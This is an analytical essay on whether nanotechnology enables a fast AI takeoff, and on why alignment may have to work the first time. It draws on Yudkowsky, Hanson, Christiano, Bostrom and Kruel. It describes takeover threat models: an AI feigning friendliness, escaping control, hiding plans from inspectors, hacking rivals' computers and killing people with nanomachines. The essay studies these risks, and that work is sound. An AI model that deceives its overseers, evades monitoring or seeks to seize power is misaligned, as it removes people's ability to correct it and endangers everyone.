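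The essay then supposes that the world has reached full nanotechnology safely and that countries are racing to make *uploads*, programs that copy a person's brain closely enough to think as that person would. One team gets working uploads a day before the others. Because nanocomputers are so powerful, the uploads run at 10,000 times human speed, and an hour feels to them like about a year. They spend the first hour fixing their own faults and raising their speed to 100,000 times human speed. The next hour feels like more than ten years, and by the end of it they may be running a million times faster than people.

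Even a small improvement could be decisive in such a world. Suppose one state makes its uploads think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anybody else does. At 10,000 times human speed, fifty minutes is nearly a year of work, or about seventeen months with the improvement. If the uploads find two more improvements of the same size in that time, they end up 3.4 times as fast as they were, while the rivals have only just become 1.5 times as fast. In our world, somebody who invents a chip that is 50% faster has to wait for a factory to be built, and everyone else learns of the invention in the meantime.

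Hanson asked whether the scenario needed enormous amounts of production. Yudkowsky thought that roughly one cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough to run more uploads than there were human researchers on the problem. On Drexler's figures, a megawatt powers 10<sup>22</sup> instructions per second. The scenario therefore depends heavily on how many instructions per second it takes to run one brain at normal speed, which nobody knows. If it takes 10<sup>15</sup>, a megawatt could run a thousand uploads at 10,000 times human speed. If it takes 10<sup>18</sup>, a megawatt could run only one upload at that speed.

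Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "really believe in any of this". He expected somebody to use the new computers to create an unfriendly AI by brute force, after which the world would soon end. His serious conclusion was only that the more of its own supply chain and research a competitor contains, the faster its improvements build on each other and the less stable a race becomes. That seems right, but everybody in this story already has nanotechnology when the uploads arrive. The story supports the claim that nanotechnology would make a takeoff faster, but gives little evidence of how quickly an AI could develop nanotechnology in a world without it.

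### What a week's lead is worth

Suppose two groups start with identical factories and grow at the same rate, but one starts earlier. If its lead is *L* and the factories double in a time *d*, it will have

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

times as much machinery as its rival. For various doubling times, this gives:

| Doubling time | Advantage from a lead of one week | Lead needed for a hundredfold advantage |
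|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | About 10<sup>18</sup> times, on paper | 18 hours |
| 1 day | 128 times | Nearly 7 days |
| 1 month | 1.18 times | Nearly 7 months |
| 1 year | 1.01 times | Nearly 7 years |
| 15 years | 1.001 times | 100 years |

The last row uses Hanson's 1999 estimate of how long the world economy takes to double. A week's lead gives almost no advantage in an economy like ours, but it could give a large one if factories doubled every day.

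Having many times more factories than a rival does not by itself give anyone control of the world. If the first factory weighs 1 kg and doubles every day, its owner has 128 kg of factories after a week, when a rival who started a week later has 1 kg. Neither could defeat an army with that. The owner reaches a million tonnes after thirty doublings, or a month, and by then the rival has nearly 8,000 tonnes.

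Machinery that doubles every 10,000 seconds would reach a million tonnes in three and a half days. But if building each kilogram takes 100 million joules, the last doubling alone would require about five trillion watts, more than all the world's power stations produce on average. Freitas's heat limits would also apply long before anybody had 10<sup>18</sup> kg of machinery.

Once growth reaches a limit of this kind, the exponential advantage begins to disappear, so a lead is useful only if its holder acts on it before the others catch up. A reader of *Total Nano Domination* argued that if intelligence also has an upper limit, a group that starts thirty minutes early simply reaches it thirty minutes early. Another replied that thirty minutes might be enough to break into the rivals' computers.

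The formula also assumes that both sides grow equally fast, but an AI with better designs might grow faster. If its factories double every day and everyone else's double every two days, it will have about 33,000 times as many factories after a month, even if both sides started together. Better thinking could therefore matter more than a head start, provided that it shortens the doubling time. It won't help much if the speed of the chemistry or the supply of energy limits growth.

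Hanson accepted the basic logic in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a 2003 mailing-list message in which he considered a local factory that could copy itself within a year. He wrote that full self-reproduction could give a large and sudden advantage to the first commercial or military power to achieve it. The size of the advantage would depend on earlier production costs, and its suddenness on the reproduction time.

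### Hanson's objections

Hanson (1999) doubted that anyone would reach that position alone. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he accuses futurists, himself included, of expecting too much *autarky*, or economic self-sufficiency. Our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed, and he thinks people still picture the future that way. But modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour, in which specialists get better at one thing and buy the rest.

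He applies this to what he calls "genie" nanotechnology, a single device that makes almost any product, including itself. Manufacturing was then about 15% of the American economy, and the equipment for it about 5%. Cheap atomic-scale machinery would directly reduce only the equipment cost. Making all manufacturing cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which would take far better AI than anybody had.

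This argument is strong against a nanotechnological revolution without advanced AI, but much weaker against the scenario that worried Yudkowsky, where advanced AI comes first and could do the automating.

Hanson also argued against the assumption that production would move into the home. In December 2008 he wrote that "there is no general law of increasingly local production", a remark that the Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)* quotes with approval. He thought people had generalised too much from the personal computer. *[SEQ RERUN] Whither Manufacturing?* summarises his view as a trade-off between the savings and costs of large plants. Factories could also differ in how general they are. According to *Social Scenarios*, Hanson's contribution to a volume on the effects of nanotechnology, a "general" factory might make most consumer goods, or only most kinds of mattresses.

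These remarks about where customers will get their furniture are sensible, but they don't show that a self-sufficient factory is impossible. Hanson agreed that high levels of autarky are physically possible. He expected people to trade instead because trading is more efficient. An AI that wanted to escape human control might choose autarky anyway and accept the lower efficiency.

How much a nanofactory would lose by being isolated from the world economy depends on who else has the technology. Suppose the factory would otherwise double every day, and isolation made it grow a hundred times more slowly. It would then double every 100 days, which is still 55 times faster than the world economy in Hanson's argument, which doubles every fifteen years, or about 5,500 days. But if the rest of the world also had nanofactories, and could trade parts and designs for them, the isolated factory would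 fall behind very quickly. Hanson's economic argument is therefore convincing only if no project has the technology to itself for long.

Robin Hanson thought that no single project would outgrow the rest of the world. In a December 2008 comment he objected to "the extreme degree of intelligence postulated". A week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail would have to know how to build a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's combined. In 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he asked how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else combined. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging an entire industry. He considered intelligence a collection of many separate skills, which would take thousands of good software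 modules.

Parts of this have turned out to be wrong. Hanson expected software to be collectively much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for human in conversation. The language models of the 2020s do this easily, and they acquired most of their skills by training one general kind of network on enormous amounts of data, rather than from thousands of separately written modules. But his claims that progress in software mostly comes from cheaper hardware and that projects learn a great deal from each other have held up well. Training requires huge numbers of chips, which are made by an international industry, and rival companies use similar methods.

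### The case for a gradual takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He defined a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a gradual takeoff would involve growth of about 19% a year, several times as fast as the world economy has ever grown for long.

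He argued that before anyone can build an AI that transforms the economy within a year, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one that transforms it more slowly. People would build and use the worse one because it would still be enormously valuable. By the time the better one appeared, the world would already contain many AIs nearly as good, so no project would start far ahead.

Self-replicating factories show the strength of this argument and where it might fail. As a factory goes from making 90% of its own parts to 99% and then 99.9%, each kilogram of bought parts is enough for 10, then 100, then 1,000 kilograms of new factory. Each step would be worth a lot of money, so companies would probably take it as soon as they could, and people would see complete self-replication coming. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's own story of 25 countries. But a factory's growth becomes exponential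 only at 100%. A series of small improvements can therefore end in a sudden change, at least for whoever is first to make the final improvement.

Yudkowsky believed that intelligence might have such a threshold. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size and otherwise similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities and rockets. He called this a light suggestion, not proof. Christiano replied that chimpanzees were not selected for skill with technology, so there was no reason for that skill to evolve early. AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they should find most of the useful abilities along the way. Christiano's argument seems better for AI as companies now develop it, though it doesn't rule out an unnoticed threshold.

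Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about where to start measuring a takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky originally expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point. Christiano's takeoff could also last only a few years, but he expects the world to change dramatically before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, whereas Yudkowsky thinks life could look fairly normal until shortly before the end. In a later exchange, Christiano granted that they might make the same predictions for the near future, though he thought they probably didn't.

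### What has happened so far

AI has improved very quickly in the 2020s, but over months and years. Several companies have stayed close to each other, and whichever takes the lead usually loses it within months. By late 2026 these companies were using their models for much of their programming and a growing part of their research, while people still set the direction. This doesn't look like a takeoff of hours to weeks inside one project.

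Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it. In this broad sense, AI has been improving itself for some time without stalling or exploding, which is a problem for the idea that self-improvement must do one or the other. Yudkowsky could answer that he meant an AI that no longer needs people for the work, which does not yet exist.

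Amdahl's law gives the answer some support. If AI does a quarter of AI research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the research is only a third faster. If AI does 90%, the research is ten times as fast, and at 99% it is a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so a modest effect today is compatible with a very large one later. The present evidence favours Christiano, but it comes from an early stage of automation, when his predictions and Yudkowsky's differ least.

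Even if AI rapidly became more intelligent, its physical power might grow more slowly. In 2025, researchers at Forethought described an *industrial explosion*, in which AI and robots build more robots and factories at an increasing rate. They expected robots to drive this growth at first, and nanotechnology later. Starting with robots considerably changes the argument for a hard takeoff, because robots multiply much more slowly than nanofactories are supposed to.

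If a robot workforce doubled every year, a week's lead would give the leader only about 1% more robots than a rival, and even a year's lead would give it only twice as many. Growing from a million robots to a billion would take ten doublings, or ten years. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the growth would still take about four and a half years. People would probably notice a robot industry of that size, and rivals could build their own.

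Nanotechnology might then arrive in a world already full of robots and automated laboratories. The AI could develop it more quickly there, but so could other AIs, and the first nanofactory would have to compete with a far larger industry than today's. A hard takeoff in physical power would require one project to get nanotechnology well before its rivals and scale it up before they could respond. If no project could do this, an AI might think far better than people for years while still depending on their mines, power stations and chip factories.

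## How nanotechnology supports the claim that alignment must work the first time

Programmers often release faulty software and fix it later. According to the claim that alignment must work the first time, this approach fails once an AI is able to take over, because the fix would come too late. Nanotechnology is one reason a fix might not come in time.

### From first mover to first critical try

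Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which contains the one-week estimate, describes a *first-mover effect*, in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to cross some threshold of ability. This assumes that the first AI across the threshold can wipe out humanity if it has the wrong goals, and can stop later AIs from doing so if it has the right ones. He cites humans as a precedent, because we crossed the important thresholds a little before any other species and ended up with all the technology.

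The chapter gives three examples, and nanotechnology is the threshold in only one of them. In the first, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, before any other project can do the same. In the second, an AI solves the protein folding problem three days ahead of its rival and gets nanotechnology six hours ahead, which may be enough time to disable the rival's research. In the third, an AI takes over the Internet and keeps other AIs out.

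If no single AI could cause a worldwide catastrophe, it would be enough for most AIs to be friendly, and researchers could copy each other's successes. With a first-mover effect, only one team has to succeed, but it must succeed on its first attempt and before a more careless team builds a powerful AI. As in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky preferred to prepare for the harder case. A plan designed for slowly growing AIs fails completely if there is a sharp jump in ability, while work on a friendly first mover would still be useful if there is no jump.

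In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" and asked how far ahead of its rivals a project usually is. He looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build: two kinds of nuclear bomb, satellites, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The leader was one month to five years ahead. Even one month is longer than a takeoff of a few days, so he thought it very unlikely that two projects would go through such a takeoff at the same time.

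He also showed how a moderate lead could be decisive in a slower takeoff. Suppose projects take nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence in month 12. Its rival won't reach the first of these stages until month 15, so the leader has three months to shut the rival down before then.

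A country or AI with such an advantage might not use it to take over the world. The United States didn't during the four years when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. But Bostrom pointed out that an AI could keep secrets more easily than any government, because its parts would be perfectly loyal and a rival would find no disgruntled employees to bribe.

Secrecy is central to Bostrom's takeover scenario, which has four phases. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same online reading group, summarises them. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing everybody. In the book, Bostrom illustrates this last phase with hidden nanofactories that release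 nerve gas or tiny robots worldwide at the same moment. People would learn that alignment had failed only when the AI no longer had a reason to hide it.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse. If an AI could get strong nanotechnology, that would resolve Davis's doubt, because the AI would have a specific way to turn thought into physical power.

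Yudkowsky coined the phrase "first critical try" in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. The critical try is the first time people run an AI at a level where it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He agrees that people can learn many things from weaker AIs beforehand, but they couldn't learn from failing the critical try because they would be dead. He doesn't think alignment is impossible. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

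He lists several kinds of AI that would be dangerous enough for the try to be critical:

- one that can build nanotechnology and has permission to do so,
- one that can design it, get onto the Internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients,
- one that can get onto the Internet and build a smarter AI on the computers it hacks,
- one that can manipulate people as if they were machines,
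- one that can improve itself until it is able to do some of these things.

Nanotechnology matters to this claim partly because people might ask an AI for it. Yudkowsky argues that keeping AI weak would not keep anyone safe for long, because two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leading project would therefore have to use its AI for a *pivotal act*, something big enough to stop all the others. His example, which he calls a mild overestimate of what is needed, is to have nanomachines destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. An AI that can do this can also kill everyone, so its makers would be choosing to make the critical try.

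Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in their 2025 book as a gap between *before* and *after*. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing it, but after the gap it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it. They again use the example of a space probe, which nobody can reach after launch. They define the gap by what the AI could do, without specifying how it would do it.

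### When correction comes too late

Suppose that an AI with the wrong goals starts to act on them. Let *H* be the time until the harm is irreversible, *D* the time until people notice, and *R* the time they then need to stop it. Correction fails if

*H* < *D* + *R*.

"Irreversible" has to include a permanent loss of control, because people who survive but can no longer stop the AI also can't try again.

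Strong nanotechnology would make all three quantities worse. Factories that double in hours would shorten *H*. The first machines would lengthen *D*, because they would be too small to see and could start in a beaker. An AI that made its own chips and electricity would greatly lengthen *R*, because people could no longer stop it by cutting off its supplies.

An AI that doesn't depend on people also has one less reason to leave them alone. An AI might be able to kill nearly everybody with a pandemic or a nuclear war, but it would then lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. As long as it needs them, killing them would defeat most goals it might have.

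But nanotechnology has no effect on whether the AI has the wrong goals. The chance of disaster is roughly the chance that alignment fails on the critical try, multiplied by the chance that nobody can correct the failure. Nanotechnology raises the second chance, perhaps almost to 1. The chance of disaster is then about the same as the chance that alignment fails, whether that is 50% or 1%. So getting only one try does not imply that people will probably fail, because that depends on how well the lessons from weaker AIs carry over to the critical try.

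Two invented cases show how much the timing matters. In the fast case, the AI has a nanofactory after a week, as in the 2008 chapter, and a million tonnes of machinery three and a half days later, ignoring the limits on energy. In the slow case, it needs three years of work in laboratories that people own.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Time to irreversible harm, *H* | 10 days | 36 months |
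| Time to notice, *D* | 9 days | 6 months |
| Time to respond, *R* | 14 days | 12 months |
| Time left over | None: 13 days too late | 18 months |

In the slow case, people have time to correct the AI, find that the correction failed, and correct it again, so they get more than one try at alignment.

The table assumes that people notice the slow project after six months, but a project that lasts years is also dangerous if nobody notices it. Suppose that inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering the AI's plan in any given month. In the fast case, they have about a 3% chance of discovering it within ten days. In the slow case, they have 24 months in which a discovery would still leave time to respond, and about a 92% chance of making one. Slow development is safer mainly because it gives people more time to discover the plan while they can still respond, even if they are no more vigilant.

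The 92% figure assumes each monthly inspection has an independent chance of success. A clever AI might find a hiding place where the inspectors never think to look, in which case 24 inspections would be no better than one. If there is a one in five chance of this, the 92% falls to about 74%.

### Dependence on human laboratories

The most direct objection is that the fast case can't happen. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 essay, argues that no AI could design a new kind of self-replicating machine without completely new experiments. Excellent laboratories would have to run those experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how the prototypes failed. People run the laboratories, so they could delay nanotechnology for years. Meanwhile, they could study AIs far more capable than themselves, and improve or shut down the ones that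 turned out badly.

An AI might try to hide its experiments inside harmless-looking ones, but according to the essay, most of what it needs to know is specific to nanomachines, so it would not learn this from unrelated work. An AI could also start from living cells, which already copy themselves, but it would still need a great deal of research to make them communicate, run complicated software and connect to the Internet.

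This also leads the essay to criticise the pivotal act. A team that wanted its AI to destroy the world's GPUs with nanomachines would have to give it laboratories and do whatever it asked. That would remove the team's best safeguard, the AI's dependence on people, when the team knows least about the AI's goals. The essay seems right to me about the order of steps, since building nanomachines is a job for a much better tested AI than the first.

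Replies to the essay focused on how far prediction could replace experiment. One cited AlphaFold as a warning against arguments like the essay's. Another suggested that a careful designer could include backups and self-correcting parts, so that the whole would still work even if most of the design failed. These replies make a shorter *H* more believable, but nobody in the discussion showed that the number of experiments could fall to nearly zero.

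A bigger problem is that, by the essay's own account, the delay works only if the people in charge want it and the rest of the world cooperates at least a little. A company that hopes to sell new materials may gladly give its AI a laboratory. The essay also predicts that its argument will weaken over several decades as factories, robots and biotechnology improve. Automated laboratories that take instructions from an AI already exist for some kinds of biology.

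An AI that needs people has a good reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Its dependence gives people time, but its good behavior during that time may not be evidence of its goals. If it behaves well for ten years because it has to, its makers will have learned little about what it would do once it no longer needed people.

### Defences that develop alongside

Even a fast attack might fail if the world had better defences by then. In an online debate in 2024, one participant accused Yudkowsky of imagining a superintelligence in a world that otherwise looks like ours. They argued that nanotechnology would probably arrive gradually and spread widely, after earlier inventions had changed what people could defend themselves against. Some people might exist as uploads, which no biological virus could infect. Their opponent replied that nobody has a theory of how much ability a given investment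 in AI will produce, and that this ignorance is no reason to expect ability to grow smoothly.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more detailed case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029 and AIs kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objected that the AIs' ability to attack grows enormously in this scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes.

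Buterin estimated that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so even measles would barely spread. The calculation doesn't cover weapons that need no human carrier, and he grants that it leaves out insect-sized drones. Nanomachines that drift on the wind would be a similar exception.

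Buterin also argues that imperfect defences can help, because an AI in a comfortable position may not risk it on an attack that could partly fail. Suppose the AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 60 and defeat at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. Defences that lower the chance from 90% to 50% would therefore deter the AI, even though an attack would still succeed half the time. But an AI that expects its chances to improve can wait, and nanotechnology would improve them.

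Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI of similar strength could foil any particular attack, but he doubted that such an AI would exist. In his scenario, all the leading AIs are misaligned and work together, and people would ask these same AIs to build the defences. Abram Demski, another researcher in the discussion, added that the AIs could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson thought people might catch them. A company could ask human experts for their fifty best ideas for defence, compare these with the AI's list, and be suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo thought few people would agree on what such an omission meant.

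Kokotajlo also feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose, while Davidson thought six months would be fine because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build. Both could be right, since the value of a lead depends on how quickly machinery doubles. A friendly AI that is slightly behind is a good defence if the machinery is robots, but may be no defence against nanofactories, which would double faster.

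### Practice on weaker systems

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn more from earlier failures than Yudkowsky claimed. He expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments on weaker AIs, as they do in other fields.

Yudkowsky doesn't deny that such experiments are informative, but he argues in *AGI Ruin* that they take place under different conditions. Developers can't train an AI by letting it kill people and then penalizing it. They have to train it where mistakes are survivable, and its good behaviour has to persist where they are not. An AI that behaves well because it can't yet overpower humans may stop behaving well once it can.

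Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to show how much the conditions an AI is trained in differ from those it must later work in. Letting an AI fail at building nanotechnology a million times until it learned how would be too expensive. An AI that succeeds must therefore be able to apply what it has learned to tasks very unlike its training, and its good behaviour must carry over to those tasks too. The example shows that the difference is large, but Yudkowsky needs other arguments to show that good behaviour is less likely than skill to carry over.

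One of these is about problems that appear late. An AI might change its outward behaviour to look aligned. Yudkowsky suggests that if we know nothing else, we should guess that about half of all the problems will first appear after this one. This is not an estimate of how hard the later problems would be to solve.

Researchers could try to produce the late problems early, in AIs too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky thinks this would help only if they predicted all the dangerous problems, managed to reproduce them, and found solutions that still worked in stronger AIs. These conditions are hard to meet, but partial success would still help. If researchers found and solved nine out of ten problems in advance, the critical try would be much more likely to go well than if they had solved none.

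Researchers would have few intermediate AIs to practise on if takeoff lasted days, but many generations of them if it lasted ten years. Nanotechnology reduces their opportunities to practise only if it helps cause a fast takeoff.

Suppose an AI broke into another company's computers during a test, and its makers noticed within days and switched it off. That would support Christiano's expectation that AIs will fail in instructive ways before they can take over, because humanity would have survived the first serious failure and researchers could study it.

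Defenders of the first-try claim could accept all this, because the failure would have happened before the gap, while people could still switch the AI off. An AI planning a takeover would have a strong reason to avoid an attack that its victim would notice within days. We also know only about the failures that somebody discovered, so we can't infer from them how long a well-hidden plan would go unnoticed.

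It would be more useful to know how well the repairs last. Repairs that hold in later, more capable models will strengthen the case for learning through practice, but if the same kind of failure keeps returning in models that are harder to monitor, Yudkowsky's worry will look better founded, with or without nanotechnology.

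## Whether nanotechnology is a premise or an example

Yudkowsky's worry about repairs that don't last would remain even if strong nanotechnology were impossible. People have argued since at least 2010 about how much of the rest of the case would remain. Some critics think an AI without nanotechnology would be too limited to deserve special attention. Others think nanotechnology was only an example, and a badly chosen one.

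### What the early texts claim

In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky used "rapid infrastructure" as another name for nanotechnology. By August 2006, he was treating nanotechnology as one kind of rapid infrastructure among others. In a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that a powerful enough intelligence might soon have molecular nanotechnology, "or some other form of rapid infrastructure" (Yudkowsky, 2006). He kept the phrase in the 2008 version.

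The chapter's argument requires some way for an AI to get factories, or something that does their job, much faster than people could build them. This doesn't have to be nanotechnology, but strong nanotechnology is the only form of rapid infrastructure that these texts describe in any detail. Proving it impossible would remove the general premise's only worked example without refuting the premise.

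Whether that matters depends on what the example was doing. Let *N* be the claim that a capable AI could get strong nanotechnology soon enough to use it in a takeover, and let "risk" mean that an AI permanently takes power from people. Then

P(risk) = P(*N*) × P(risk | *N*) + P(not *N*) × P(risk | not *N*).

Nanotechnology could play any of three roles:

- It is a *necessary premise* if P(risk | not *N*) is zero.
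- It *raises the probability* if P(risk | not *N*) is above zero but lower than P(risk | *N*).
- It is an *illustration* if the two are equal, because the AI would find another way that is just as good.

To see how much the role matters, suppose that P(*N*) is 0.3 and P(risk | *N*) is 0.5. These numbers and the values of P(risk | not *N*) in the table are invented.

| Role of nanotechnology | P(risk) if not *N* | Total risk | Total after setting P(*N*) to zero | Share of the risk removed |
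|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary premise | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | All |
| Raises the probability a lot | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 55% |
| Raises the probability a little | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 7% |
| Illustration | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |

Two people could agree completely about the chemistry and still disagree about whether it matters, because they assign different values to P(risk | not *N*), which experiments with microscopes can't determine.

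The table assumes that P(risk | not *N*) stays the same when we learn that *N* is false. Whether it does depends on why *N* is false. If too few chemical reactions work reliably, the AI's other options are as good as before. But if an AI can't replace experiments with thought, it would also be slower at designing diseases, robots and chips. Learning this might lower P(risk | not *N*) from 0.4 to 0.2, so that the total would fall from 0.43 to 0.20 instead of 0.40. An objection to the speed premise can therefore weaken the wider case more than an objection to the possibility premise.

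### Kruel's objections

Alexander Kruel thought the case for AI risk relied heavily on nanotechnology. Writing as XiXiDu on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, he questioned the evidence behind the claims of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010). The post received over 500 comments. In January 2011 he called it outdated, but he didn't change its conclusions.

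Kruel illustrated his complaint with a story in which an AI improves itself until it is superhuman. Since nobody needed advanced nanotechnology to build it, it has none, and it can do very little despite its intelligence. So it solves all the open problems of nanotechnology and secretly mails the solutions to a researcher, who founds a company. The AI later buys the company's shares, installs a front man and uses persuasion to gain control of the technology.

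Every step of the story depends on the one before, and nobody has tested any of them. Kruel asked how such reasoning differs from writing fiction. He objected to people treating a conclusion as established and then basing further conclusions on it, but he didn't claim that the story was impossible.

His later post *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* turns the complaint into a dilemma in which an AI must either control advanced nanotechnology or rely on the help of a whole technological civilization. To show why, he imagines sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists back in time to conquer the Roman Empire. Even if each had a machine gun, he thinks, the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition. The visitors would know how to make more but would lack the industry to do it.

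In this comparison, nanotechnology matters to the argument because without it the visitors would need Roman mines and workers. With a nanofactory, they could make ammunition out of whatever was lying around, and the Romans would be in serious trouble.

Kruel thought that an AI in this position couldn't build a new Intel or Apple over a few years without its makers noticing. He also argued that before an AI improves itself, it has to predict how the improved version will behave, and that its makers could use the same methods to predict the AI's behavior. The second argument is weaker now, because today's models consist of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can reliably read a model's plans from them. An AI might also take a chance on a successor that it couldn't fully predict. The first argument is better, but it assumes that the AI has to hide the help it gets. People may openly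 give an AI money, laboratories and staff if they profit from what it does.

*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* also lists five premises that must all be true for an intelligence explosion:

1. Fast self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible, which includes getting the necessary resources.
4. It is what normally happens when somebody builds a generally intelligent AI.
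5. People will develop such an AI quickly.

Kruel concludes that the case is strongly *conjunctive*, meaning that it fails if any one of its premises fails. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. But the third premise implies the first two, because anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. That leaves three probabilities to multiply, which at 80% each give 51%. Kruel is right that the case is conjunctive, but his list makes it look more fragile than it is.

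Even Kruel didn't think that nanotechnology was necessary for every kind of AI risk. When pressed, he gave about a 1% chance that somebody would soon stumble on a simple program that could improve itself and take over, and said he was uncomfortable giving a number. He added that AI could be dangerous without a sudden intelligence explosion. He was objecting to the much higher confidence of people who expected one.

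### The appeal to unknown methods

Kruel raised the matter again around the end of 2010, in a discussion of one of the Institute's fundraising drives, when he asked where a donor's money would do the most good. He wrote that an AI with nanotechnology would certainly be much more dangerous than one that could only attack computer networks. But if the realistic threat was an AI that could only attack networks, then preventing it was not so different from protecting infrastructure against solar storms and electromagnetic weapons.

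Another participant replied that Kruel was analysing the wrong thing. Good programmers don't secure software just by fixing reported holes, because there are always holes that nobody has found. Any list of methods that an AI might use will likewise be incomplete. The participant imagined a world where a car had killed Drexler before he thought of molecular nanotechnology. People there might compare AI hackers with human hackers, decide that AI was no great threat, and never learn what they had overlooked. Similarly, a chimpanzee could list the ways in which humans might defeat chimpanzees, find an answer to each, and feel safe. The participant concluded that people should study the power of intelligence, and that the best evidence is what happened to other species when humans appeared.

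The story about Drexler assumes that strong nanotechnology works. If it doesn't, the people in the story lose nothing by never having heard of it. The chimpanzee is a better example, since humans really did have methods that no chimpanzee could have listed.

Kruel answered that there has to be some limit to arguments from unknown methods. If an AI can't use nanotechnology, a believer can always say that it will use something nobody has thought of. "What, magic?" he asked. He compared this to saying that aliens are hiding when somebody points out that there is no sign of them. Such an argument can explain away any evidence against it.

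The participant replied that the cases differ because the main doubt about aliens is whether they will turn up at all, while progress in computing and neuroscience gives people a reason to expect advanced AI. The participant also accepted that refutations can count. If nobody could name a single method that greater intelligence would improve, that would be evidence that intelligence isn't so powerful. But Kruel's examples were nanotechnological, biological and computer warfare, which are all technological arms races that favor the more intelligent side.

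This concession brings the two positions closer than either writer seemed to notice. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that superior intelligence would give an AI decisive power. Suppose also that each proposed method has a 30% chance of holding up under close examination if it would, and a 5% chance if it wouldn't. On these invented figures, finding that one method fails lowers our confidence from 50% to 42%, and finding that five fail lowers it to 18%, provided the failures are independent. So the participant is right that ruling out nanotechnology alone should change our minds only a little, and Kruel is right that ruling out a series of methods should change them a lot.

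Human history is better evidence that an AI's unknown methods could be powerful than that they could be fast. Our species took hundreds of thousands of years to get from its first tools to factories, and for most of that time it was not obviously dominant. Chimpanzees couldn't have used that time to stop us, but people watching an AI could use a long delay to stop it. An unknown method would therefore have to be fast or easy to hide, as well as powerful, and the chimpanzee example gives little reason to expect speed or concealment.

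In another exchange with Kruel, somebody tried to support the general claim without naming any technique. The writer argued that human technology does some jobs far better than anything that evolved, and that evolution would have needed millennia to catch up. Human intelligence, the argument continued, is mainly responsible for this technology, and machines could in principle do the same inventing and would do it significantly better than people. The writer gave a confidence for each step and was more than 80% sure of the conclusion. Kruel disputed the comparison with evolution, because technology still hasn't matched the echolocation of bats or the efficiency of photosynthesis. He also thought that inventors rely heavily on trial and error. Another reader agreed that building and testing things takes longer than designing them.

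Few people would now deny that machines can do some of the work of inventing. But even if every step of the argument is true, it shows only that machines could be better inventors than people, not that they could build a new industry in weeks. The argument doesn't need nanotechnology because its conclusion is much weaker than the one-week estimate.

### A detail that puts readers off

In 2013 a LessWrong member writing as leplen, who worked in materials science, wanted to drop nanotechnology for the opposite reason. In *For FAI* (Friendly AI), leplen asked whether molecular nanotechnology puts "our best foot forward". Leplen was already convinced that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth by ordinary political means, and so thought nanotechnology irrelevant to the case for AI risk.

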